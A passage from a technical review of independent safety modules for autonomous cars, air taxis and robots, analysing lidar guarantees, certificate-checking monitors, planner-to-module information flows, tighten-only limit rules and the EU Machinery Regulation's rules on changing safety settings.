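The number of obstacles also makes the test look larger than it was. The same vehicle can appear in many frames, so the 7,565 obstacles are not independent. If they were, finding no misses would mean that the true miss rate was probably below 1 in 2,500. If each of the 16 scenes counts as one trial instead, the formula that gave 22% for the twelve trials at Siemens gives about 17%, so up to about one in six clear-weather scenes could still contain a missed obstacle.

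The Waymo test did not measure false alarms. It accepted any underestimate of distance, so a detector that constantly reported a wall one metre ahead would have passed. The test is therefore evidence that the method rarely misses obstacles in clear weather, but it does not show that a car using the method could drive normally.

### The simulations

Bansal and colleagues then tested the complete system in a driving simulator, with Apollo 5.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, as the planner. Each run began with the car heading toward another vehicle in its path. The team tried eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s in steps of 5, and ten starting distances, from 10 to 100 m. They repeated every combination ten times in three set-ups, which makes 2,400 runs:

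- **Planner only:** Apollo drove the car without the module.
- **Full braking:** the car braked from the first moment, which shows the best result that braking could achieve.
- **Missed obstacle:** the module was active, but the team removed the obstacle from the list that Apollo sent to it.

The simulated car could brake at 7.5 m/s², and the obstacle was 0.75 m high. With a latency of 0.01 s and a margin of 0.1 m, the formula gave a maximum safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This speed implies that the simulated lidar was certain to detect the obstacle only within about 21 m, although its range was 100 m. Its 32 lasers were spread over a wider angle than the 64 on the Waymo cars, so its beams were further apart.

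At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the car with the missed obstacle did exactly as well as the car that braked from the start. The module did as well as braking allows, as the theory predicts. Some collisions were still unavoidable. From 15 m/s, for example, a car needs at least 15 m to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle 10 m away.

At higher speeds, the car with the missed obstacle crashed more often than the car that braked from the start. It still stopped safely in some runs, because a beam happened to hit the obstacle beyond the guaranteed distance or a false alarm made the car brake early. In runs with a long starting distance, Apollo also slowed the car on its own. The team had removed the obstacle from the list that Apollo sent to the module, so Apollo itself may still have detected it. That would make this test somewhat easier than a real miss.

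The simulations give only a rough speed limit because they included no runs between 15 and 20 m/s. The latency of 0.01 s also looks too short. The team measured worst-case computing times of about 0.038 s for detecting obstacles and 0.010 s for deciding whether to brake. With these added together as the latency, the maximum safe speed would be 17.4 m/s. A lidar also typically takes 0.1 s to complete a scan, as Nesti and colleagues note about their rover, and including that would lower the limit to 16.7 m/s. The correction is small and would not change which runs counted as safe, but a certified system would need to use the longer latency.

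The module was much faster than the planner's perception. Its obstacle detection took about 7 ms on average, while the network that picks out objects for Apollo took 69 ms and sometimes as long as 129 ms. A simple method is easier to verify and can also give the car more time to brake.

In a separate run, the team placed the obstacle in the next lane, where the car did not need to stop. Brief false alarms caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed. About 2 s into the run, the module detected the obstacle before Apollo did. The car started at only 1 m/s, so the run is little evidence of how often the module would brake unnecessarily in fast traffic.

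### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee that the car will stop in time holds only under certain conditions. Each condition excludes some situations in which a person could be hurt.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The obstacle stands still or moves away | People walking toward the car, crossing traffic and oncoming traffic |
| The sensors work and their data arrive on time | A broken lidar, lost messages and an attacker who sends false laser signals |
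| The air is clear enough for the beams to return | Dense fog, smoke, heavy rain and dust |
| The obstacle's surface reflects enough light | Very dark, mirror-like or transparent surfaces |
| The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit | Thin poles at long range |
| At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle | Objects within about 6.7 m of the lidar on a Waymo car |
| The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration | Ice and worn brakes, unless the calculation allows for them |

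The first assumption is the most restrictive. If a person walks toward the example car at 1.6 m/s and the module detects them 60 m away, the car is still travelling at about 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) when it reaches them. The module accounts for an obstacle's movement when deciding whether to brake, but the maximum-speed formula does not. *Synergistic Simplex*, the 2026 successor that lets some of the planner's data into the module, keeps this assumption. It notes that the guarantee suits motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, and describes crossing traffic as an open problem.

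The assumption that the sensors work matters because Perception Simplex requires separate detection methods but not separate sensors, so a fault in a shared lidar could blind both the planner and the module. Nesti and colleagues chose lidar over cameras for their rover's module partly because poor lighting can spoil an image, and partly because manufacturers already sell certified lidars that do not need a learned model to interpret their data. The module reduces each scan to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45° to either side. This method is easier to check than Depth Clustering but gives a much coarser picture of the surroundings.

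The effect of poor visibility on a lidar is partly predictable. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, a range of 75 m would fall to 7.5 m, and with a margin of 0.5 m, the example car's maximum safe speed would fall from 25.7 to about 8.0 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 0.75 m, so the beams of a lidar 2.2 m above the road would not reach the ground, and the guarantee would not apply at any speed. The module also has to detect that visibility has fallen. Bansal and colleagues leave that to other methods, and if those fail, the car may drive too fast for its lidar's reduced range.

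The width condition is less of a problem. Neighbouring measurements from the Waymo lidar are 0.136° apart, so an obstacle at the maximum range of 75 m has to be about 17 cm wide to be sure of being detected. The lidar could miss a pole 10 cm wide until the car was about 42 m away. At 25.7 m/s, the car could not stop in time, so engineers would have to lower the speed limit for the guarantee to cover such poles.

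The proof by Bansal and colleagues also doesn't cover all of the software they ran. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that filter out noise and group the remaining points into objects. A filter that removed a real obstacle as noise would cause the kind of silent miss that the module exists to prevent. The Waymo test found no such case, but a test on 16 scenes is much weaker evidence than a proof.

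### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts an earlier version of the design to air taxis that land vertically. A lidar under the aircraft scans for obstacles below, and the override makes the aircraft stop and hover. The detectability bound is simpler than the one for cars because it only requires each side of an obstacle to span at least two gaps between beams. With beams 1° apart, two gaps span about 0.7 m at a distance of 20 m.

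An aircraft's ability to slow down varies with wind, weight and the condition of its engines. A fixed worst-case assumption, including two failed engines, limited deceleration to 1.34 m/s², so the aircraft had to descend slowly. The 2023 version estimates the available deceleration during flight and uses the lowest recent value. In a simulated landing from 100 m, that value averaged 4.25 m/s², and the landing took 34.2% less time. The aircraft avoided every obstacle in the simulations. These did not include a planner's perception system and treated every obstacle as one the planner had missed.

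The faster descent brings a risk that the fixed assumption avoids. If an engine fails or the wind suddenly changes, the maximum safe speed drops at once, but the aircraft needs time to slow down. Until it slows, it may be unable to stop before hitting an obstacle the module has just detected.

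## Can the device send information to the module without weakening it?

A planner has the least influence over its safety module if the module accepts no information from it. But the module then measures only shapes and distances. It stops for an empty cardboard box just as it would for a crouching child, and it doesn't detect the hazard when a robot arm carries an open cup of water over a laptop. The planner may well have the missing information, but a module that relies on the planner's reports can be misled by false ones.

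### What needless stops cost

A larger protective field lets a robot run faster, but more passers-by walk into it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a method for finding the best compromise. A camera recorded where people stood and walked around two working robot cells over several shifts. Software then calculated how much time each possible field would have cost:

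loss = *c*ₛ × *λ* + *c*ₚ × (1 − *v*/*v*ₙ)

The first term is the time lost per stop, *c*ₛ, multiplied by the number of stops, *λ*. The second is the time lost because a smaller field forces the robot to run at a speed *v* below its normal speed *v*ₙ. Suppose a large field allows full speed but causes six stops an hour, and the robot loses 40 s at each stop. It loses 240 s an hour. If a smaller field causes only two stops an hour but slows the robot by 3%, it loses 80 s to stops and 108 s to the lower speed, a total of 188 s.

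In one of the two cells, the method reduced the field from 1.744 to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both cells, though two cells are a small sample. The paper also cites a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% of respondents reported that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

Learned perception reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested an unfenced two-armed soldering robot on a production line. A neural network looked for obstacles in lidar data and slowed or stopped the robot. The robot took 159 s per motor without safety pauses, but it made 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, or one every 172 s. Slowing and pausing for people therefore added roughly 8% to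 the time per motor. Kim and colleagues work for Neuromeka, the company that makes the robot.

A module limited to shapes and distances also misses some hazards. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of moving a cup of water over a laptop, where the same movement with a dry sponge would be fine. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) contrasts pouring hot water into a mug with pouring it onto a hand. Alexander Robey, a researcher quoted in that article, says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks.

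### Why a simple module makes both kinds of mistake

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) want a driverless car's module to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a module with its own simple perception cannot meet all three requirements.

Their example is snow, which reflects laser light. If the module brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points are close, it can miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but might also stop the car for snowflakes. An algorithm that filters out the snow would solve this, but it would probably make the module too complex to verify.

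Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a more general limit. Suppose a paper bag and a rock of the same shape are lying in the road. Let *α* be the probability that the module lets the car drive into the rock, and *β* the probability that it stops the car for the bag. Let *δ* measure how much the module's data differ between the two cases, from 0 for no difference to 1 for data that always distinguish them. Then:

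*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

If *δ* is 0.2 and the module stops for only 10% of bags, it must let the car drive into at least 70% of rocks. No decision rule can avoid this, because the module's data for bags and rocks are too similar. The car can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as steering around the object. Otherwise, the module needs more information, either from better sensors of its own or from the planner.

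### The case for an adaptive safety layer

Some critics would replace the independent stop with software that works more closely with the planner. In *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (Electronic Design, 2025), Andrew Singletary argues that full stops damage equipment and hold up production. He also complains that an independent safety system ends a test without showing developers what went wrong. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which sells the kind of software he recommends.

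This software uses control barrier functions, which correct a robot's movement only as much as safety requires. In a simple version, the distance *h* to a boundary may shrink no faster than *k* × *h*, so the robot slows smoothly as it approaches instead of stopping abruptly. With *k* = 1 per second, it may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the boundary, but only at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away.

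None of this requires the module to accept information from the planner. The module can measure *h* itself, and it can send developers the reasons for its stops over a one-way link. Singletary's main example also used fixed limits. In 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School fitted an experimental aircraft with 3Laws software that limited its position, altitude and acceleration.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* makes more use of meaning. It proposes a decision gate, which rejects inappropriate plans, and an action gate, which enforces physical limits on the robot's movements. Both should be independent of the robot's main model: they should share no parameters or training objectives with it, and as little training data as possible. But engineers should design the gates to work together, because the robot may be unable to do anything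 useful if each gate applies its strictest rule.

The paper illustrates this with a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it far enough from the child. The action gate increases the clearance from 0.3 to 1.0 m, slows the robot and sends it to a more distant counter.

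This is a thought experiment, and it depends on the robot recognising that the pan is hot. If it doesn't, the clearance stays at 0.3 m, so the child still has the ordinary protection against collisions. The paper also acknowledges that gates built on large models may make the same mistakes as the planner, because models from different companies can share training data.

A gate that judges one proposal at a time is also less reliable when the planner can keep proposing different actions until one passes. If the gate wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, Wan and colleagues calculate a 40% chance that it accepts a dangerous action within ten attempts, and a 92% chance within fifty. Trying again after a rejection is normal behaviour for a planner, so this can happen without malice. Wan and colleagues recommend that the module instead work out in advance a set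 of actions that it can show to be safe. A speed limit is a simple example, since it permits every speed below a certain value.

### Certified Control: evidence the planner cannot forge

Jackson and colleagues, at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, propose to let the planner do the difficult perception and have a small monitor check the result. Checking is often much easier than finding, as with a completed sudoku. For a car driving through snow, the process works like this:

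1. The lidar signs its readings with a secret key, so the monitor can detect any alteration.
2. The planner filters out the snow and selects readings showing that the road ahead is clear.
3. It sends these readings to the monitor with its proposed action, in a package called a certificate.
4. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the full width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size. If all three checks pass, an obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps cannot be within the stopping distance.

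The planner chooses the readings, but it cannot hide a person by leaving some out. Each distant reading shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the planner omits the readings from a person, it leaves a hole and the certificate fails the third check. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues state the underlying principle in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, which is that the evidence must rest on the presence of readings, never on their absence.

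#### The tests

Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the planner filtered out the confetti and the monitor accepted the certificate. They then altered the planner to filter out plastic cables too, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate and blocked the unsafe action.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the planner's part. However, 2,064 of the planner's lines came from general-purpose libraries, leaving 98 written for the purpose. The benefit should grow with a realistic planner, whose neural networks are much harder to verify. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs its checks correctly. They also used an automatic solver to confirm that the checks rule out obstacles of the specified size, for up to 100 points.

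The gap permitted between readings determines which road users the monitor can be sure of detecting. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues), a longer draft of the same work, gives a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at a distance of 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m. The 90 cm figure applies at 70 mph and would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. By the same ratio, the monitor could be sure of detecting a person 50 cm wide only within about 53 m. A smaller gap would extend that distance but require more readings, and the monitor already took tens of milliseconds to check a certificate.

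Guajardo and colleagues extended the certificate to moving objects by grouping the points into objects and giving each object a velocity. They tested it in four scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. In one, based on the 2018 Uber crash, a bicycle crossed the road and the monitor detected that it was too close for the car's speed, which would have triggered emergency braking.

#### What the monitor trusts

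| Part | Does safety depend on it? | Consequence of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and its signing key | Yes | False readings could show a clear road |
| Monitor and its stored settings | Yes | The monitor could accept weak evidence |
| Motor controller and brakes | Yes | The car might not stop |
| Planner's perception and snow filter | No | The car could stop needlessly |

A signature proves where a reading came from but not when it was taken. Unless the lidar also signs the time, a faulty planner could reuse readings from before a person stepped into the road. The settings also need protection, including the stopping distance and permitted gaps, which Jackson and colleagues list among the certificate's parameters. If the monitor accepted the planner's figures for these, the planner could loosen the limit without forging any readings.

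Missing laser returns create another problem. Guajardo and colleagues represent the sky and anything beyond the lidar's range as points at infinite distance. If the lidar signed such a point whenever no light came back, dark clothing that absorbed the beam would look like open space.

Certified Control can prevent needless stops for snow but not for a paper bag because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a bag and a falling rock can leave gaps of the same size in the evidence. The design also adds a new cause of needless stops, since a bug could prevent the planner from producing a valid certificate even when the road is empty. This added risk matters most for devices that cannot stop safely.

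### Synergistic Simplex: using the planner's outputs unchecked

*Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, lets the device send the module more information. It extends Perception Simplex, whose geometric module brakes for some harmless obstacles in neighbouring lanes because it has no lane data. The new design gives the module the planner's lane estimate without requiring evidence that the estimate is correct.

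The module then divides the view into three zones. It brakes for an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

#### The fault graph

To work out which outputs the module may use, the paper draws the software as a graph. Each node is a function, such as lane detection, and each arrow shows that a fault in one function can spread to another. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at the final driving decision. Each arrow also has a probability:

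- *f*₁ is the probability that a lane detection fault makes the driving decision fail.
- *f*₂ is the probability that an obstacle detection fault does so when no module intervenes.
- *f*₃ is the probability that a lane detection fault spreads to the module, once the module uses lane data.

Suppose *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.8 and *f*₃ = 0.5. The table gives the probability that the driving decision fails.

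| What is faulty | No module | Strict separation | Module uses lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

With both the lane fault and the obstacle fault present and no module, either fault can cause a failure, so the probability of failure is *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ = 0.82. Subtracting the product avoids counting twice the cases where both faults would cause a failure. A strictly separate module stops the obstacle fault, leaving only *f*₁ = 0.10. If the module uses the faulty lane data, it misses the obstacle fault half the time, so that fault contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is then 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.46.

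#### Independent, upstream and downstream functions

The paper calls two functions independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. It treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent and allows the module to use lane data. The second row of the table shows that the probability of a failure remains 0 if only obstacle detection fails.

An upstream function, such as a preprocessing step that cleans up the sensor data, feeds into obstacle detection. If the module also used this function's output, a single fault in the function could make both the planner and the module miss the same obstacle. If the fault has a 0.5 probability of spreading to the module, and a missed obstacle has a 0.8 probability of causing a failure, the probability that the fault causes a failure rises from 0 to 0.4. The paper therefore prohibits the module from using upstream functions.

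A downstream function, such as route planning, uses the results of obstacle detection. Sending its output back to the module would create a loop, which the graph does not allow. The paper excludes these functions too, but only because its analysis cannot handle them. It does not prove that using them would be unsafe.

#### Sending limits back to the planner

The module also sends information back to the planner. If a planned action would break a safety constraint, the module reports which one, and the planner can propose another action. The module checks the new action and brakes if it is also unsafe. The planner cannot loosen a limit this way, because the module applies the same check to every proposal.

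However, the exchange takes time, and waiting for a new plan delays braking. The paper's proof assumes that a safe action is always available, so the module would have to begin the exchange early enough to leave room for braking.

#### The experiments in CARLA and nuPlan

The paper tests the lane data in CARLA, with the learned driving model TransFuser++ as the planner. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each setup ten times in clear weather with no other traffic.

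| Setup | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Module with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

With the obstacle in its lane, the car never finished the route with either module, because each run ended when the car stopped. With the obstacle beside the lane, no car collided, and the lane data prevented most of the needless stops, raising the number of completed routes from one to seven. That is a substantial improvement, but ten runs in one simple scenario are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. The cars that finished took about 44% longer than cars driven by the planner alone.

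TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from the module, so the team tested that link separately in nuPlan, another driving simulator. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%) in which an obstacle in its lane would otherwise have forced it to stop. The team compares this with CARLA, where no car finished, but the two simulators used different planners, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the link. The team has not tested both links together in one vehicle.

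### Does the guarantee survive?

*Synergistic Simplex* claims to preserve the safety guarantee of Perception Simplex. This is correct in a narrow sense, because the original guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection, and the new design still handles those faults when the lane data are right. All of the paper's experiments assume correct lane data, so none of them covers the case in which the probability of failure rises from 0.10 to 0.46.

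In that case, the lane data effectively loosen the limit. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s² and has a reaction time of 0.2 s, so it needs 21.75 m to stop. A person is standing in its lane 22 m ahead. The planner misses the person and also misplaces the lane boundary, so the person appears to be in the next lane and the module only releases the throttle. If that slows the car by 1 m/s², it hits the person at about 13.7 m/s (49 km/h), even though the module detected the person at the right distance and nobody changed a stored limit.

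The paper's defence is that a car needs correct lane data to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But a lane error often does no harm by itself, which is why *f*₁ is only 0.1 in the example. It becomes much more dangerous when the planner has also missed an obstacle, which is when the car needs its module. Engineers can also test brakes and estimate their failure rate far more easily than they can for a neural network that detects lanes.

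The link does more harm the more often both faults occur together. Suppose the planner misses an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and gets the lane wrong in 1 of every 100. If the errors are unrelated, both occur in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. The link raises the probability of failure by 0.36 in those cases, which adds 3.6 failures per million encounters. But if half the missed obstacles come with a lane error, for example because low sun blinds the camera, the link adds 180 failures per million. Without the module, missed obstacles would cause about 800 failures per million, so the module is still worth having, but the link could remove more than a fifth of its benefit.

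Such shared errors are plausible because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, and in the CARLA tests both came from the same learned model. The paper's definition of independence rules out a path from one function to the other, but not a common cause that affects both. A statistical test of how often the two fail together would be better evidence of independence than the absence of a path between them.

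#### Checking the lane data

A module could reduce the risk by requiring evidence for the lane estimate, as in Certified Control. Chow and colleagues designed such a check, which first confirms that the proposed lane lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching lines in a signed camera image. On recordings from real cars, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system. Openpilot corrected each error within a few seconds, but a car at 25 m/s travels 50 m in two seconds.

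The check sometimes rejected good estimates when the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. A module could then treat its whole view as the car's own lane, which would be safe but would bring back the needless stops. Chow and colleagues call lane evidence "inherently less trustworthy" than lidar evidence because lane lines are a social convention, not a physical barrier.

The image can also be misleading. A Tesla on Autopilot once almost hit a concrete barrier, presumably because it mistook a reflection on the barrier for a lane line. Chow and colleagues therefore added a lidar check that the lane lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the lane. But the monitor relied on the planner to work out where the ground was, so part of the evidence still went unchecked.

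### Letting the device tighten a limit but never loosen it

A stricter rule avoids having to trust the planner's data. The module may accept a request from the planner only if it makes the limit tighter. If *L* is the stored distance and *r* is the distance the planner requests, the module uses:

*L*ᵤ = max(*L*, *r*)

If the module stores a minimum distance of 2.0 m, the planner can raise it to 3.0 m when children are nearby, but no request can lower it below 2.0 m. Wan and colleagues prove a similar result for sets of actions. The module can safely narrow its approved actions to those the planner also suggests, since this can only shrink the set. Skipping its own check when the planner reports high confidence would not be safe.

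This rule suits hazards that depend on meaning. A learned model could add a ban on carrying water over a laptop, or increase the clearance around a hot pan. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a robot whose language model uses fixed templates to turn spoken or written instructions into safety settings. If these settings could only add to the built-in limits, a misunderstood instruction might make the robot less useful but could not remove those limits. The safety case can rely only on the built-in limits, because the planner may fail to request anything more.

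The rule has to cover combinations of limits, because tightening one can loosen another. The example vehicle uses a field of 2.0 m at 2 m/s but only 0.95 m at 1 m/s. If the planner requested a lower speed limit and the module immediately switched to the shorter field, the field would be too short until the vehicle slowed down. The module should switch only when its own sensors confirm the lower speed.

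A stricter requirement is also not always safer. A faulty or compromised planner could request such a large distance that the device never moves. This is mostly a nuisance for a warehouse vehicle, but a sudden stop can be dangerous for a car on a motorway or a humanoid in mid-step. Those devices need a limit on how abruptly a request can take effect, or a safer response than stopping.

The main drawback of this rule is that the planner can no longer prevent needless stops. In the CARLA experiment, the lane data helped only by making the module brake less, so under this rule the car would have completed one route in ten instead of seven. The rule would also prevent NVIDIA's building cameras from muting a forklift's scanners inside a trailer.

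Letting the planner choose between complete settings that engineers have already shown to be safe avoids some of this loss. The example vehicle could request a field of 0.95 m as long as the module also limited the vehicle to 1 m/s. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses a similar method, although a safety engineer makes the final choice. It pairs each candidate field with a speed low enough for that field, so an error in the camera data may make the setting inefficient but not unsafe. This approach cannot help with the paper bag, because driving over it at full speed is safe only if the planner has identified it correctly.

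## Who may change the limits, and what does the law require?

Even if the planner can only tighten the limits, someone has to be able to loosen them. If a warehouse fits new brakes, carries different loads or narrows its aisles, the distance set last year may be too short or needlessly long. The module therefore needs to let people change the limits in either direction without giving the planner a way to loosen them.

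### An authorised change, step by step

Suppose a warehouse narrows its aisles, and the example vehicle's 2.0 m field now reaches the shelves at every bend. The site's safety engineer decides to reduce the top speed from 2 to 1.5 m/s so that a shorter field is enough.

1. She repeats the risk assessment. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 0.56 m while braking. With the 0.4 m margin it needs 1.41 m, and she chooses 1.45 m.
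2. She connects the configuration software for the safety controller and logs in under her own name.
3. She unlocks the settings with a password or a key switch. Software cannot turn a key, although a humanoid might.
4. She enters the new speed limit and the new distance together. The controller calculates a checksum from all its settings, and she compares it with the checksum of the approved file. A typing error or another vehicle's file would almost certainly give a different code.
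5. She drives the vehicle toward a test object at 1.5 m/s and checks that it stops about 0.44 m short. She then commands 2 m/s to confirm that the module stops the vehicle for speeding.
6. She records the old and new values, the checksum, the test results, the date and her name.

The speeding test matters because the two values depend on each other. If the new distance took effect but the old speed limit stayed, the vehicle could hit a standing person at almost 0.8 m/s, and a test at 1.5 m/s would not reveal the problem.

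A password stops the planner from changing the limits only if the planner has no access to it. It also doesn't prevent an authorized person from entering a wrong value, so the procedure needs the assessment before the change and the test after it.

### Which limits are ordinary settings?

Users can change the safety limits on some robots with a few taps on a screen. According to *Safety*, a chapter of Standard Bots' manual for the RO1 robot arm, the safety settings are locked by default. To change them, a user taps "Unlock", re-enters the robot's PIN, edits the values and taps "Apply Settings". The default preset limits the tip of the tool to 0.75 m/s, and users can edit the individual limits after switching off the preset. The manual tells users to do a full safety assessment under the robot standard ISO 10218-2 before production, but entering the PIN doesn't show that they have done so,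 and a shared PIN doesn't identify who made the change.

| Setting on the RO1 | Where someone changes it | Can it loosen protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall speed and acceleration limits | Safety settings | Yes |
| Force and acceleration that count as a collision | Safety settings | Yes |
| Speed slider | Robot menu | No, it can only lower the maximum |
| Speed limit for one movement | The robot's program | No, the lowest limit always applies |
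| Mass of the payload | The robot's program | Indirectly |

A request may tighten a speed limit but never loosen it. For example, a planner that wrote the arm's programs could slow a movement but not exceed the overall limit.

Standard Bots explains that the arm's ability to sense a collision depends on its configured payload mass, and a program can set that mass at any step. A planner could therefore make the arm worse at detecting contact by entering the wrong mass, without unlocking anything. Engineers who list the settings a planner must not change should include values like this one, even if the manual does not classify them as safety limits.

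### People who defeat safeguards

People do not always use the authorised route. In a survey of metalworking firms published in 2006, the German accident insurers estimated that people bypass about 37% of protective devices on machines, either permanently or some of the time. This shows that bypassing can be routine, but the figure is twenty years old and is based on respondents' estimates. It also mostly concerns guards and interlocked doors, so it cannot give a rate for scanners on mobile robots.

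People who remove a safeguard usually do so to get the work done. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, includes a method for predicting this. For each task, the designer asks whether the machine would be faster, easier to see into or more convenient to use without the safeguard. If so, someone will probably be tempted to remove it.

The same method would suit the example vehicle. If needless stops make deliveries late, a worker may be tempted to tape over the scanner, although a well-designed scanner triggers a stop when covered. If the planner's driving causes most of the needless stops, improving the planner protects the limit better than a stronger password would.

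### Updates sent over a network

Remote updates again raise the question of who may change a limit. An engineer at the manufacturer might approve a new settings file once and send it to 200 vehicles. She is a named person with a proper login, and the checksum will match on every vehicle, but nobody has driven each one toward a test object, even though floors and brakes differ from site to site. One wrong assumption would affect all 200 vehicles at once.

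The update service needs a connection with permission to write to the module. If that connection is always open, an attacker or a planner with network access may find it. Signing the update file helps, as long as the planner cannot obtain the signing key.

A manufacturer could let each vehicle download the file but have the module reject it until the vehicle is parked, someone has turned a key and the vehicle has passed a stop test. At 15 minutes per vehicle, that would take 50 hours for the whole fleet. Updates that affect only the planner could skip this procedure, provided the module's safety case does not depend on how the planner drives.

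### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's main law on these questions is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It covers warehouse vehicles, robot arms and working humanoids. It excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules, so it does not govern driverless cars on public roads.

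The central passage is section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems. Point (d) requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. It then states that "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" generated by the machine or by operators, including while the machine is learning, "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations".

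The grammar leaves some doubt about what the machine must not do. If "generated" describes "rules", the ban covers only rules that the machine or an operator created, and it might not cover the manufacturer's 2.0 m limit. A second version of the ban, later in the same section, has a comma after "rules", which suggests that "generated" describes the modifications instead. That reading fits the purpose better, since the sentence begins with limits that the manufacturer has set. On this reading, a planner must not be able to replace 2.0 m with 1.0 m.

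The ban also applies to people. The Machinery Regulation's definition of an operator includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs a machine, so the safety engineer in the example is an operator. Her change to 1.45 m is acceptable only because the lower speed limit keeps it from creating a hazard.

This duty applies to the design of the control system. A PIN alone probably does not satisfy it, because a PIN checks who is changing the limit, not whether the new value is dangerous. The module could also calculate the required distance itself. It would then accept 1.45 m with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s but reject it with 2 m/s.

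The ban applies less clearly when no stored limit changes. If a module continues to learn and starts detecting people at 1.4 m instead of 2.0 m, its learned parameters have changed, and a court or regulator could reasonably treat them as rules. But a planner that starts turning more tightly around racks changes no setting of the safety function, so other provisions would have to cover that case, such as the general duty to prevent hazardous situations and the requirement that an autonomous machine's movement take account of risks in the area where it works.

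Several other requirements support the ban:

| Requirement | Consequence for the example vehicle |
|---|---|
| Protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption | A default password would hardly be adequate |
| Prevent hazards from connected devices, including remote ones | A technician's laptop or an update server must not become a way to endanger people |
| Collect evidence of interventions in the software or changes to its configuration | The vehicle records a change from 2.0 to 1.0 m, whether or not it was legitimate |
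| Keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload | An inspector can find out which version was running |
| Let the user test the safety functions | The warehouse can check the stopping distance itself |
| Make protective devices hard to bypass | The designer has to expect that people will try |

The manufacturer must enable the log so that a national authority can check compliance. This requirement does not give an injured worker the right to see the log.

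If the state of the art makes an objective in the annex unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

### A duty to prevent changes, not to separate hardware

Section 1.2.1 does not require the planner and the module to run on separate computers. A manufacturer could use a shared processor and still comply if memory protection and access rules reliably prevented the planner from changing the limits. A module on its own computer would not comply if the planner could log in and change them.

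The legislators who wrote the Machinery Regulation stated explicitly where they wanted independence. Where safety demands it, the regulation requires self-propelled machines with a driver to have an emergency means of slowing and stopping, with a "fully independent" control in case the main one fails. It has no equivalent requirement for a planner and a safety module.

The closest rule for autonomous machines concerns remote supervision. A mobile machine's control system must perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a remote supervisor gives orders. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are allowed only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices work. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a remote supervisor a button that mutes the scanner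 so that a stuck vehicle can creep past a person.

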